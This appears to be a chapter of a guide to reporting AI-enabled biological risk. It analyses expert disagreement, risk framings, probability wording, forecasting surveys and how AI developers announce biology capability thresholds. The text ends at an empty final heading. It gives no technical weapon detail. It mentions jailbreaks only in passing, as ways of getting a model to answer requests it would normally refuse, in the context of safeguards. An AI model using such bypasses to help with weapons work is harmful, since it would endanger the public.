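Joint texts can hide how much experts disagree. For *Anonymous answers*, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours asked 12 biosecurity experts about AI and biological risk, offering them anonymity so that they would speak candidly. One called ChatGPT "completely uninteresting" as a threat, but said biological design tools had changed their priorities. Another thought that technical work once expected to take decades might now take months or years. A sceptic said they had heard for 20 years that each new technology would turn everyone into a potential bioterrorist.

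These experts agreed more about precautions than about the danger. The one who dismissed ChatGPT wanted better synthesis screening, and so did one who saw an urgent need for action on AI. Most of the group could probably have signed this statement:

AI may increase biological risk, and governments should strengthen synthesis screening.

The statement would be accurate, but an official reading it would not learn that the signatories disagreed about whether chatbots matter at all. Experts who cannot agree on an account of the risk may therefore move on to recommendations, which are easier to agree on.

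The verbs in a negotiated text sometimes show where the parties stopped agreeing. INHR/CNAS ask governments to "establish" screening policies for synthetic DNA, but only to "consider under what circumstances" regulation of open-source models might be appropriate. Supporters and opponents of regulation can both accept the second request. According to RAND, participants in Paris called for "clear, audience-appropriate risk communication", and it is hard to imagine anyone objecting to that. Vague wording can still be worth accepting. Chinese and American organisations both endorsed the INHR/CNAS text, and some of them might not have done so if its language on open-source models had been firmer.

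Organisers also limit disagreement by choosing who attends. The Paris workshop drew its participants from what Attal-Juncqua and colleagues call "advanced industrial economies", so it could not show how poorer countries see the risk. The same people and organisations also recur across documents. Patricia Paskov co-wrote the Paris proceedings and belonged to the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Kwan Yee Ng, another member of that group, is from Concordia AI, which endorsed the INHR/CNAS recommendations. Some overlap is unavoidable in such a small field. One expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours thought that few people worldwide had spent more than a few hundred hours on the subject, and warned that the field could become "prematurely anchored to certain paradigms". When several reports agree, readers should not count each as an independent confirmation.

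Funders can affect an assessment without changing its findings. The Department of Defense helped shape the scope of the National Academies study, which excluded chatbots. Founders Pledge, a charitable organisation, paid for the INHR/CNAS dialogue. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey et al., 2025), an NTI report that Teran co-wrote, acknowledges that the work would not have been possible without support from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. None of this shows that a funder dictated a conclusion, but groups that depend on a few funders may find it easier to study the risks those funders already care about.

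Disclosing experts' interests lets readers decide how much to allow for them. The National Academies publish biographies of committee members, including one who works at Ginkgo Bioworks and advises a venture capital firm that invests in biotechnology. Disclosure does not remove these interests, but excluding everyone with commercial ties would have deprived the committee of much of its practical knowledge.

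Anonymous answers protect people who fear contradicting a colleague or funder, but they make expertise harder to judge. One of the 12 experts said they had never worked on AI and biological risk, yet that expert's answer appears beside those of specialists. An organiser can reduce this problem by publishing each person's field, experience and interests without a name. In the Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. Organisers can compare the rounds to see whether opinions converged.

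Voting can also help a large group set priorities before its members agree on the answers. IET's *bioengineering threats rated as a top biosecurity risk* describes how 41 experts submitted 450 questions about Britain's biological security, then debated and ranked them to select the 80 most urgent.

If experts give numerical estimates, an account can include the lowest and highest beside the middle one. It can also report disagreement in words. A short account of the 80,000 Hours interviews might read:

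Of 12 biosecurity experts, at least three played down the threat from chatbots, while at least two expected chatbots to give more people access to dangerous knowledge. At least three favoured stronger synthesis screening.

This is longer than the statement most of the group could probably have signed, but an official can use it to see where to ask further questions. It would also need a date, because the interviews took place about a year before publication, when Rishi Sunak was Britain's prime minister.

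## Choosing how to frame the risk

Experts who agree on their findings still have to decide how to frame them. They can focus on the people AI might help to cause harm, the worst harm it might allow, the steps an attacker must complete or the defences that might stop an attack. Each framing draws attention to some parts of the risk and away from others, so two accurate accounts can lead an official to spend money in different places.

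### Lowering barriers and raising the ceiling

Many writers divide the risk in two. AI might lower barriers, so that more people could cause a level of biological harm that is already possible. It might also raise the ceiling, so that someone could cause worse harm than anyone could before. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) gave an early version of this division and introduced the term "biological design tools".

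Sandbrink argued that language models mainly lower barriers by making existing knowledge easier to find and use, while design tools mainly raise the ceiling of harm by extending what skilled people can do. Used together, they might enable more people to cause greater harm, and he called this combination a crucial area to follow.

Separating concerns about barriers from concerns about the ceiling helps officials see that they may need two sets of policies. Someone worried about barriers will look at chatbot safeguards and trials with novices, while someone worried about the ceiling will ask who can get the most capable design tools and the data behind them. Screening DNA synthesis orders helps with both concerns.

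But the harms match the products only loosely, as Sandbrink acknowledged. Design tools could also lower barriers if their designs worked without laboratory testing, and language models might eventually become the best design tools. A law that treats chatbots only as a problem of access could therefore go out of date. The division also leaves out motive. Sandbrink considered terrorism with an AI-designed pathogen improbable, partly because very few people would want to attempt it. He called the risks in general still largely speculative and asked for studies comparing AI with the internet alone, which researchers have since carried out.

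Later writers have kept the division and added a timetable. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes current models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, and treats more harmful pathogens as a risk from future design tools. According to Chan and colleagues, developers released almost as many AI-enabled biological tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years, but that count doesn't show how many could raise the ceiling.

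### The NTI statement, passage by passage

NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, from July 2025, presents the same division to an international audience. It opens with benefits: new vaccines and treatments, faster detection of outbreaks, economic development and less disease. It turns to harms in the third sentence. This order allows biologists, and people from countries that hope to gain from AI, to sign without seeming to oppose the technology. The statement does not estimate the size of the benefits or the harms, so a reader cannot weigh one against the other.

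That third sentence is also the boldest in the text. The signatories write, in the present tense and without a hedge, that advances in AI "also increase the risk" of a deliberate or accidental release. They hedge their more specific claims. As AI advances, it is "likely to lower barriers" for malicious actors and "could raise the ceiling" on the harm they can cause. The signatories were apparently more confident about the barriers than the ceiling, but a busy reader may remember both claims as equally firm.

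The signatories write about "AIxBio capabilities" in general and do not use the words "chatbot" or "language model". Sandbrink, who also signed, had linked each harm to a kind of AI, and this wording removes that link. Experts who disagree about whether chatbots matter can accept it, but it gives little help to an official who has to choose between regulating chatbots and regulating design tools.

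The signatories give a time estimate only for the ceiling, the AI-enabled design of pathogens worse than those in nature. They write that this could be feasible "within the next few years" if nobody develops sufficient guardrails, and add that the timeline is uncertain. Saying that somebody could do it is a much weaker claim than saying that somebody probably will. The period also has no fixed end, because NTI still invites people to add their names, and someone who signs in 2026 endorses a later "next few years" than someone who signed in 2025. Naming a calendar year would have avoided this problem, though fewer experts might have agreed on one.

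The signatories then describe a scenario "as damaging as the COVID-19 pandemic or potentially much worse". Almost every reader remembers the pandemic, so the comparison conveys severity without technical detail, but it doesn't indicate likelihood. The signatories attribute the scenario to "a sophisticated malicious actor", a qualification readers can easily overlook. Someone who combines the passage on barriers with the one on COVID-19 may conclude that AI will soon let almost anyone start a pandemic, which the signatories do not claim.

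The signatories address practical difficulty in one sentence, granting that building a virus from an AI design is "not trivial" and adding that the technological barriers keep falling. They do not mention tacit knowledge or cite any trial. They also warn that AI could weaken existing defences and that AI agents doing research could accidentally increase the risk, two concerns that the division into barriers and ceiling leaves out.

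The statement ends with a call for governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to work together on governance and technical guardrails, but it assigns no particular tasks. NTI made its own recommendations in a separate announcement. It asked governments and private funders to pay for guardrails on biological AI tools, research funders to reward responsible development, and governments to spread good practice through guidelines, regulations and financial incentives. Signatories of the statement did not sign these recommendations, so someone who opposes regulation could still support the statement's description of the risk.

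The announcement mentioned more than 35 experts, and the list had 43 names by July 2026. They include a former prime minister of New Zealand, researchers from Nigeria and India, and one employee each from Anthropic and the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience. Four work at organisations based in China. NTI lists affiliations only to identify people, so neither company has endorsed the text.

The vague passages probably helped to bring these people together. An AI company's employee could sign without saying whether the company's product adds to the risk, and a DNA supplier's employee could sign without supporting mandatory screening. Chinese and American experts could both sign because the text names no country as an adversary. This range of signatories makes the concern hard to dismiss as the view of one country or industry. But the statement mainly shows that the subject deserves attention. An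 official who already accepts that will need a document that specifies the attackers, the tools and the stage of the work that cause concern.

### Steps, layers and types of attacker

A writer can also organise the account around the biorisk chain, the steps from intention to release. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway to an attack.

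This framing favours measures at bottlenecks, the steps that stop most people. It can mislead a reader who looks for only one bottleneck, because small gains at every step can raise the risk more than removing one obstacle completely. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker must complete five independent steps and has a 50% chance at each. The chance of completing all five is about 3%. If AI made one step certain, that chance would double to about 6%. If AI instead raised the chance at every step from 50% to 60%, it would rise to nearly 8%.

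A chain also makes laboratory work look more orderly than it is, because it shows each step only once. Real projects go through repeated failure and redesign, and AI might help mainly by shortening those repetitions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies weapons risk as intentional, linear and the work of a single actor. These simplifications are reasonable for studying an attack, but they leave out accidents.

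Defence in depth means arranging several safeguards along the chain in the expectation that each will sometimes fail. This framing lets an official support a measure without believing that it will stop every attack. But nearly any safeguard can count as a useful layer, and a list of layers does not show which to fund first or whether one event could defeat several at once.

In August, RAND (2026) added structure to this framing by dividing the problem by type of attacker. Someone working alone with few resources may fail if they cannot get key information or materials. A well-funded group or a state may get past controls on these, so defenders have to persuade it that an attack would cost too much or that they would find out who was responsible. In the RAND interview, Guerra says that safeguards on AI models might stop a lone actor but will not, on their own, slow a sophisticated state with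 a weapons programme.

The strategy has nine mitigations, which fall into four groups:

- Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, partly through managed access.
- One expands the screening of biological products and the customers who order them.
- Two detect misuse by monitoring the use of AI models and sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments.
- Three aim to deter attacks through early warning, attribution (working out who was responsible) and rapid response to outbreaks.

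Shared detection is the hardest part to fit into existing institutions. Activity that looks harmless to each company may form a worrying pattern across companies, and no single company or government can build the system needed to detect it. RAND also concludes that some safeguards will take years to build and that several lose effectiveness if the United States acts alone.

The strategy concentrates on the worst cases. In an October podcast from RAND (2026), the interviewer described these as events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, which Guerra said had caused about 7 million confirmed deaths. Guerra replied that such events are not hard to imagine, since the 1918 influenza pandemic killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people. This comparison shows that a natural virus can do this much damage, but it does not help a reader judge whether anyone could make one. An official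 who is mainly worried about small attacks would need a different analysis, with different priorities.

RAND's wording varies in strength. According to the report's summary, which appears in Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, AI-enabled biotechnology "might lower" the barriers to biological weapons. In the press release, Guerra says that AI "is lowering" them. She also told the news site Axios that most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). These remarks are compatible, because AI could be lowering barriers gradually without having crossed a dangerous threshold. But someone who read only the press release would get a firmer claim than someone who read the summary.

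No outside client set these priorities, since RAND began the research itself and paid for it from its investment fund and unrestricted gifts (RAND, *AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). The strategy's main drawback may be its effect on scientists. Axios pointed out that it would restrict some tools and data that contribute to medical advances, which could slow research. Guerra's answer is tiered access, which would still let legitimate scientists use the most sensitive data. Human genome research offers a precedent, since it already uses managed access to protect people's privacy.

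### The case against "biology made easy"

All these framings depend to some extent on the claim that biology is becoming easier. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, challenged an earlier version of it. They were writing about synthetic biology, a field that aims to make living things easier to engineer, and they drew on years of attending scientific and policy meetings. They identified five "myths":

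- Synthetic biology is removing the need for skill.
- Amateur biology groups could supply terrorists with knowledge and equipment.
- Cheaper DNA makes it easier for terrorists to create dangerous agents.
- The field could be a source of radically new pathogens.
- Terrorists want biological weapons that cause mass casualties.

By "myth" they meant a misleading assumption, and they did not deny that a threat exists. They mainly argued that people with information and materials may still be unable to use them. Engineers build aeroplanes from standard, well-understood parts, but this does not enable a member of the public to build and fly one. In a synthetic biology competition, students with biological training did most of the laboratory work, even though senior scientists helped the teams. One student gave up on the laboratory after a few weeks because the project was too short to learn the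 basics. Experienced members of an amateur group said it had taken them weeks to master a basic laboratory tool.

Professional results can mislead in the same way. Jefferson and colleagues cite interviews with the scientists behind a well-known experiment. Its success depended on craft techniques that the published method did not convey, though policymakers had treated the publication as a recipe.

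The historical record also supports the critics. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with a well-equipped laboratory, repeatedly attempted biological attacks in the early 1990s but caused no disease. A US commission later judged it more likely than not that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. In 2014, Jefferson and colleagues counted three confirmed terrorist attempts to use biological agents against people, all of them small and the last in 2001. CNAS (2024) attributes the limited success of terrorists and other non-state attackers to the difficulty of building and using biological weapons.

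The critics also noticed that the same exaggeration produced both hope and fear. Scientists who promised that anyone would soon be able to engineer biology attracted money and attention to their field, but they also made it sound more dangerous.

The best reply comes from Sandbrink, who accepts that tacit knowledge matters but divides it into three kinds. He thinks AI may do little for bodily skill, such as a steady hand with a pipette. He expects it to help more with procedural adjustments that experts could explain but haven't written down, and with knowledge that normally requires a team of specialists. Jefferson and colleagues use almost the same three categories, so the two sides mostly disagree about how much of the difficulty each category accounts for.

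The technology has also changed since 2014. Beginners can now get answers to their questions from a chatbot, which cheap DNA and standard parts could not provide. Laboratory robots might eventually replace some of the hands-on skill as well. Sandbrink adds that if AI makes a project seem achievable, more people may try it, which raises the chance that someone succeeds. A warning that exaggerates how easy biology has become could have the same effect.

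The 2025 wet-lab trial cannot settle the matter, because too few novices finished and some of their failures came from bad advice about what to use. A better trial would include enough people to measure how many complete a whole project, and would record whether each person failed because of a wrong decision or poor technique. If the critics are right, better models will correct the decisions, but most novices will still fail at the bench. If Sandbrink is right, more novices should finish with each generation of models. Researchers could test his point about teams by comparing one person who has AI with a small group of specialists who do not. They could also let novices send harmless work to an automated laboratory, to see how much manual skill still matters.

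None of these trials would show what terrorists want. Jefferson and colleagues report that most leading disarmament experts considered a small biological attack a real and present risk, and a sophisticated large one very unlikely. Better laboratory results could change what a group can do without changing its aims. Evidence about intentions has to come from past cases and intelligence, most of which the public will not see.

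### A pandemic or a weapon

A government can treat a biological attack as one more kind of outbreak. This pandemic-preparedness framing favours disease surveillance, vaccines and hospital capacity, which are useful whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate. Officials can support these measures without believing that AI makes an attack likely. But the framing puts little emphasis on the attacker, who may plan around the defences.

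The national-security framing focuses first on the attacker. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) is subtitled "Winning the Race Against Biological Threats" and describes language models as able to give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen. Such language can get defence officials' attention, but it may also make cooperation with rival countries harder, which is a problem if some safeguards work poorly when one country acts alone.

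Nabi (2026), a physician and senior fellow at the Aspen Institute, argues in *Biodefense Blind Spot*, an essay for the national-security site War on the Rocks, that Washington confuses natural and deliberate biological threats. He accepts that a single "all hazards" strategy made sense when both had similar biological limits. He thinks AI ends that similarity, because an adversary could design something specifically to defeat defences built for natural disease.

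He sees the consequences in three areas. Health agencies look for disease in patients' samples, but detecting an attack early might depend on records of DNA orders and equipment sales. Vaccine programmes assume that nobody has tailored a pathogen to resist them. And a natural pandemic has no culprit, while a government that wants to deter attacks must be able to identify who carried one out.

Nabi wants existing agencies to have clearer roles. The Pentagon's research agency would lead evaluations of powerful biological design tools, and the Department of Homeland Security would enforce mandatory synthesis screening. He also proposes a federal screening platform, security evaluations before developers release the largest design tools, and more money for the government's AI testers. He recommends the screening platform partly as a competitive advantage over China, an argument that the Chinese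 signatories of the NTI statement could hardly have endorsed.

His criticism of the institutions is stronger than his argument about money. He contrasts about $20 billion for pandemic preparedness in 2024 with a proposed 35% budget cut for the main federal centre that tests advanced AI models for biological risks. But vaccines cost far more than model evaluations, so the contrast alone does not show that the government has misjudged the threat. He also backs outside experts who want at least $8 million to $10 million a year for federal AI safety work. Even $10 million is only 0.05% of the pandemic budget, so Congress could fund it with little loss of preparedness.

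Nabi also concedes that current design tools cannot create a pandemic pathogen from scratch and that experts disagree sharply about timelines. Yet in his conclusion he describes commercial AI as "capable of expert-level bioweapon development". The case for new detection and attribution systems holds without that claim, because such systems take years to build and pandemic programmes do not supply them.

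Some writers combine the two framings. RAND's strategy treats rapid outbreak response as a form of deterrence, and the Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* is built around a similar idea. A state has less reason to attack a country that would detect an outbreak early and limit the damage. There is some historical support for this in Sandbrink's suggestion that Iraq never used its biological weapons because it doubted they would work and feared retaliation. The same reasoning may not apply to an apocalyptic group that does not care about retaliation, so defences against such groups still have to rely on restricting access and detecting preparations.

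### Matching the framing to the decision

A writer can choose a framing in four steps:

1. Write down the decision the reader has to make. "Understanding the risk" is not a decision.
2. Identify which attackers and which stage of the work that decision could affect.
3. Lead with the framing that puts those attackers or that stage at the centre, and add a sentence about the most important thing it leaves out.
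4. Rewrite the opening in a different framing. If the recommendation now seems much less convincing although the evidence is the same, tell the reader how far it depends on the framing.

The table applies the third step to some common cases.

| Reader and decision | Framing to lead with | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator choosing tests for a new chatbot | Lowering barriers | Good answers on a computer may not lead to success in a laboratory. |
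| A funder deciding how openly to release a design tool | Raising the ceiling | Someone would still have to make and test any design, and open release also helps medical research. |
| A legislator voting on mandatory synthesis screening | Chain of steps | Screening protects one stage and may do little against a state. |
| A security official dividing a budget among safeguards | Defence in depth, by type of attacker | The list of layers does not show how likely each attacker is to try. |
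| A health official planning for outbreaks | Pandemic preparedness | After a deliberate attack, the government also has to find out who was responsible. |
| An international meeting seeking support in principle | Barriers and ceiling together | Experts are less sure about the ceiling, and they disagree about timing. |

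## Stating probability, severity and uncertainty

A framing draws an official's attention to one part of the risk, but the official also needs to know how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how sure the experts are. Writers often use a single adjective to convey all three. "A serious risk" could mean a fairly probable small attack, a very improbable pandemic or a danger that nobody understands well, and each calls for a different response.

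### Words with fixed meanings

American intelligence agencies learned the danger of vague wording from their October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which used confidence language without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University. That estimate and the 9/11 attacks led Congress to require checks on how analysts express uncertainty. The current directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *Analytic Standards* (2015), ties set phrases to ranges of probability. Climate scientists have a similar scale, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues drew up for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010).

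| Expression | US intelligence | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain / virtually certain | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance / about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance / exceptionally unlikely | 1–5% | 0–1% |

Intelligence analysts can call a 40% chance "unlikely" under their probability scale, but climate scientists can't under theirs. A writer who borrows either scale therefore has to print the percentages beside the words.

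Both scales work badly for rare catastrophes, because an official cannot tell from their terms that a yearly risk has grown fivefold, for example from 0.3% to 1.5%. On the intelligence scale, 0.3% is too small for any term, and 1.5% would count as "almost no chance". On the climate scale, the same rise moves an event from "exceptionally unlikely" to "very unlikely", but the second term also covers 9%.

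Most readers don't have a scale that defines probability terms, so they supply their own meanings. When 240 American intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers answered a questionnaire about these terms, they largely agreed on "likely" and "probable" but not on "possible" or "might", which are common in accounts of AI-bio risk. The policy officers consistently assigned lower probabilities than the analysts did. Mastrandrea and colleagues also cite evidence that readers adjust a term according to how bad the outcome seems, so "unlikely" may suggest a different probability for a pandemic than for a failed harvest.

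The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) both separate likelihood from confidence, which describes how good the basis for a judgment is. Someone can be highly confident that an event is improbable, or have little basis for any estimate. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. The IPCC bases confidence on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell IPCC authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they do not know.

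### Whether a range costs trust

Some experts leave out uncertainty because they fear readers will take it for incompetence. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, which tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust. In a typical experiment, some participants read a single figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Others read the figure with either a numerical range or a statement that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

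Across the four online experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations, and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. This means that a randomly chosen reader who saw a range would trust the figure less than a randomly chosen reader who saw the bare figure about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. For the vague sentence, it would be about 65% of the time. Trust in the people behind the figure hardly changed with a range (0.03 standard deviations) and fell slightly with the vague sentence (0.21). On the BBC site, readers who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" noticed the uncertainty, but the researchers detected no loss of trust.

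Accounts of AI-bio risk mostly concern the future, unlike unemployment figures, which describe the present. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) tested a forecast as well as current figures. The researchers first repeated the test with a COVID-19 statistic on 10,519 people in 12 countries, and again found that giving a range did little to reduce trust. They then showed 2,309 people in Britain either current daily deaths or a forecast for the following week. The forecast was about 591 deaths a day, with a range from 371 to 1,081, and adding the range caused no significant loss of trust in the number or its source.

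These results favour printing a range, but Kerr and colleagues found no condition in which admitting uncertainty raised trust. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier studies in which between 25% and 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

The vague sentence in these experiments was also quite different from a calibrated term such as "very unlikely", so its poor results are not evidence against verbal scales. The ranges were narrow by the standards of biosecurity, where reasonable forecasts can differ a hundredfold. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range in one experiment, readers thought the number about equally uncertain either way. A writer who reports a very wide range should probably point out how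 wide it is.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's estimates

The best-known numbers on AI-bio risk come from *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. It asked them how likely humans were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert answered 0.3%, or 3 in 1,000.

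The institute then asked how that forecast would change under 13 hypothetical AI results in early 2026. The median expert's forecast rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting benchmark. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025.

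The experts considered another hypothetical, in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a known living virus. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if two kinds of safeguard were in place. First, companies would protect their models against jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse) and keep the most capable models' weights private. Second, major economies would require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

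The three commonly quoted figures, 0.3%, 1.5% and 0.4%, are correct but do not form one sequence. The abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives them one after another, so a reader could easily conclude that safeguards cut the risk from 1.5% to 0.4%. The experts estimated a cut from 1.25% to 0.4%, in a different scenario. The abstract also doesn't mention keeping model weights private, so an official might expect the full benefit from a screening law and better model refusals alone.

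The experts' median forecast was higher for a good score on a test (1.5%) than for a world where half of non-experts could make a virus (1.25%), which is odd. The experts may have taken the score as a sign of wider progress, or medians from 46 people may be too rough to separate the two figures. Either way, policy should not depend on small differences between the forecasts for these scenarios.

Conditional forecasts like these estimate the risk if some condition is met, but not the chance that it will be met. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to judge the condition and its consequence separately. The 0.3% baseline already allows for the chance that AI improves, so it is not a forecast for a world without AI. Suppose an expert thinks the risk is 1.5% if AI reaches some level and 0.2% if it does not, and gives AI a 10% chance of reaching it. That expert's overall forecast is 0.33%.

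A later survey by the same institute suggests caution about replacing 0.3% with 1.5% once AI has met the condition. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how likely a similar event was in 2028, an outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%, even though o3 had already matched virologists on the test. The panel and the definition of the event had changed, so the two medians are not strictly comparable. Still, people who say "1.5% if AI passes this test" may decide, once AI has passed it, that the test meant less than they had thought.

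The median also doesn't show how widely the 77 forecasters disagreed. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% (1 in 20,000) or lower, and a quarter put it at 1% or higher, which is at least 200 times as high.

Three months later, the institute asked 65 of these people to forecast again. By then they knew that chatbots had not helped novices complete the core tasks of the 2025 wet-lab trial. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median would rise to 0.7%. The forecasts were closer together in the second round, and Parry and colleagues interpret this as growing consensus. But participants had also seen one another's answers, and Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it.

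### One forecast, three impressions

A writer can describe the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% in at least three accurate ways:

- The risk would be five times higher.
- The risk would rise by 1.2 percentage points a year.
- The risk would reach about one in seven over a decade.

The first version sounds dramatic but omits the starting point, so it would also describe a rise from one in a million to five in a million. The second sounds negligible, although it means that the yearly chance of an event that kills more than 100,000 people rises by 12 in 1,000. The third makes a remote possibility seem like something a reader might expect to happen in their lifetime.

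The ten-year figure comes from multiplying together each year's chance of avoiding an epidemic of this kind. At an annual risk of 0.3%, the chance of ten years without one is 0.997 to the tenth power, or about 97%, which leaves a risk of 3%. At 1.5%, the chance is 0.985 to the tenth power, or about 86%, which leaves a risk of 14%. "One in seven" therefore includes the 3% baseline risk, and the increase is 11 percentage points.

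This calculation assumes that the yearly risk stays the same for ten years and that each year is independent. The forecasters made neither assumption, because the institute asked them only about 2028. If better safeguards reduced the yearly risk from 1.5% to 0.5% after three years, the ten-year risk would be about 8%. If AI kept improving and safeguards did not, the ten-year risk could be well above 14%. A writer who uses a ten-year figure should state its assumptions in the same sentence.

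The two forecasts are easiest to compare when written with the same denominator, as 3 in 1,000 a year without the condition and 15 in 1,000 with it. News reports rarely present them this way. TIME's *In the Loop* (2025) reported that human-caused pandemics could be "five times more likely than they were just a year ago". The survey had compared two forecasts for 2028, one of them conditional, rather than the risk in 2025 with the risk in 2024. TIME also changed "epidemic" to "pandemic" and gave no starting probability in its opening sentence.

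The institute's question counts an epidemic with 100,001 deaths and one with 50 million as the same event, so the answer does not indicate how severe a typical case would be. Multiplying probability by deaths is one way to include severity. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that certain AI advances could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist from 0.1% to 0.6%, which it equates to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. That implies roughly two million deaths in an average epidemic of this kind.

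Expected deaths help a finance ministry compare programmes, but "10,000 deaths a year" suggests a steady toll like that from road accidents, when the number would be zero in nearly every year. For most readers, it is better to give the event's probability and size side by side and to specify what the event includes. Parry and colleagues counted accidental releases as well as attacks, while the report on bioterrorism covered only lone attackers, so any chart showing both sets of percentages should explain this difference.

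### What developers mean by a threshold

AI developers seldom publish a probability of harm. Instead, they announce whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that could operate other software, as "High" in biology and chemistry. OpenAI rates a model High if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic training create a known biological or chemical threat. The next level, Critical, includes models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached High and was adding the safeguards as a precaution.

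Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons risk, called CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, with known weapons. CB-2 concerns more capable users, such as a team with expert support, and new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In September 2026, Anthropic found that a model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

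OpenAI announced how it would act while the evidence was unclear, whereas Anthropic announced a judgment about what its model can do. A reader might treat the two announcements as equivalent because High and CB-1 describe similar abilities.

| Wording | What the developer claims | What a reader may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| We cannot rule out that the model helps novices. | Tests have not excluded it. | Tests showed that the model helps. |
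| We are treating the model as High as a precaution. | Safeguards are going on before the evidence is conclusive. | The model has reached High. |
| The model has reached CB-1. | In the developer's judgment, the model can give significant help with known weapons. | Someone has used it this way, or any customer could. |
| The model has not reached CB-2. | In the developer's judgment, its help with new weapons falls short of the level. | It is of no use to skilled groups. |

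Readers can easily make the mistake in the top row because most people mention a possibility only when they have some reason to believe in it, whereas a tester may have no such reason. Readers cannot tell from the phrase alone which of the companies that added safeguards in 2025 had worrying results and which had weak tests. Announcements would be more useful if companies also said what the test could have detected, for instance that it was large enough to find a doubling of novices' success but not an increase of a quarter.

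Readers may also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a "High" rating as publicity when they learn it was precautionary. Acting before there is proof is sensible when waiting could lead to serious harm, and people insure their houses for the same reason. The fair reading of OpenAI's announcement is that the company considered the ability plausible enough to pay for safeguards against it.

News reports tend to drop the distinction between a precaution and a claim about capability. Eleven days after OpenAI's announcement, TIME wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had both warned that AI tools "are reaching the ability" to assist would-be makers of biological weapons. That is a claim about capability, and including the word "precautionary" would have changed its meaning.

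To estimate the probability of harm from a finding about capability, even a definite one, an official would also need to know how many people want to cause such harm, how well the released product's safeguards work and what else stands in the way. Developers don't say how much remaining risk they would accept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 developers' safety policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the probability and severity of harm it is willing to accept. Many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

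This leaves outsiders unable to check whether a company has crossed its own threshold. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published policy, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

### Whether to give a number at all

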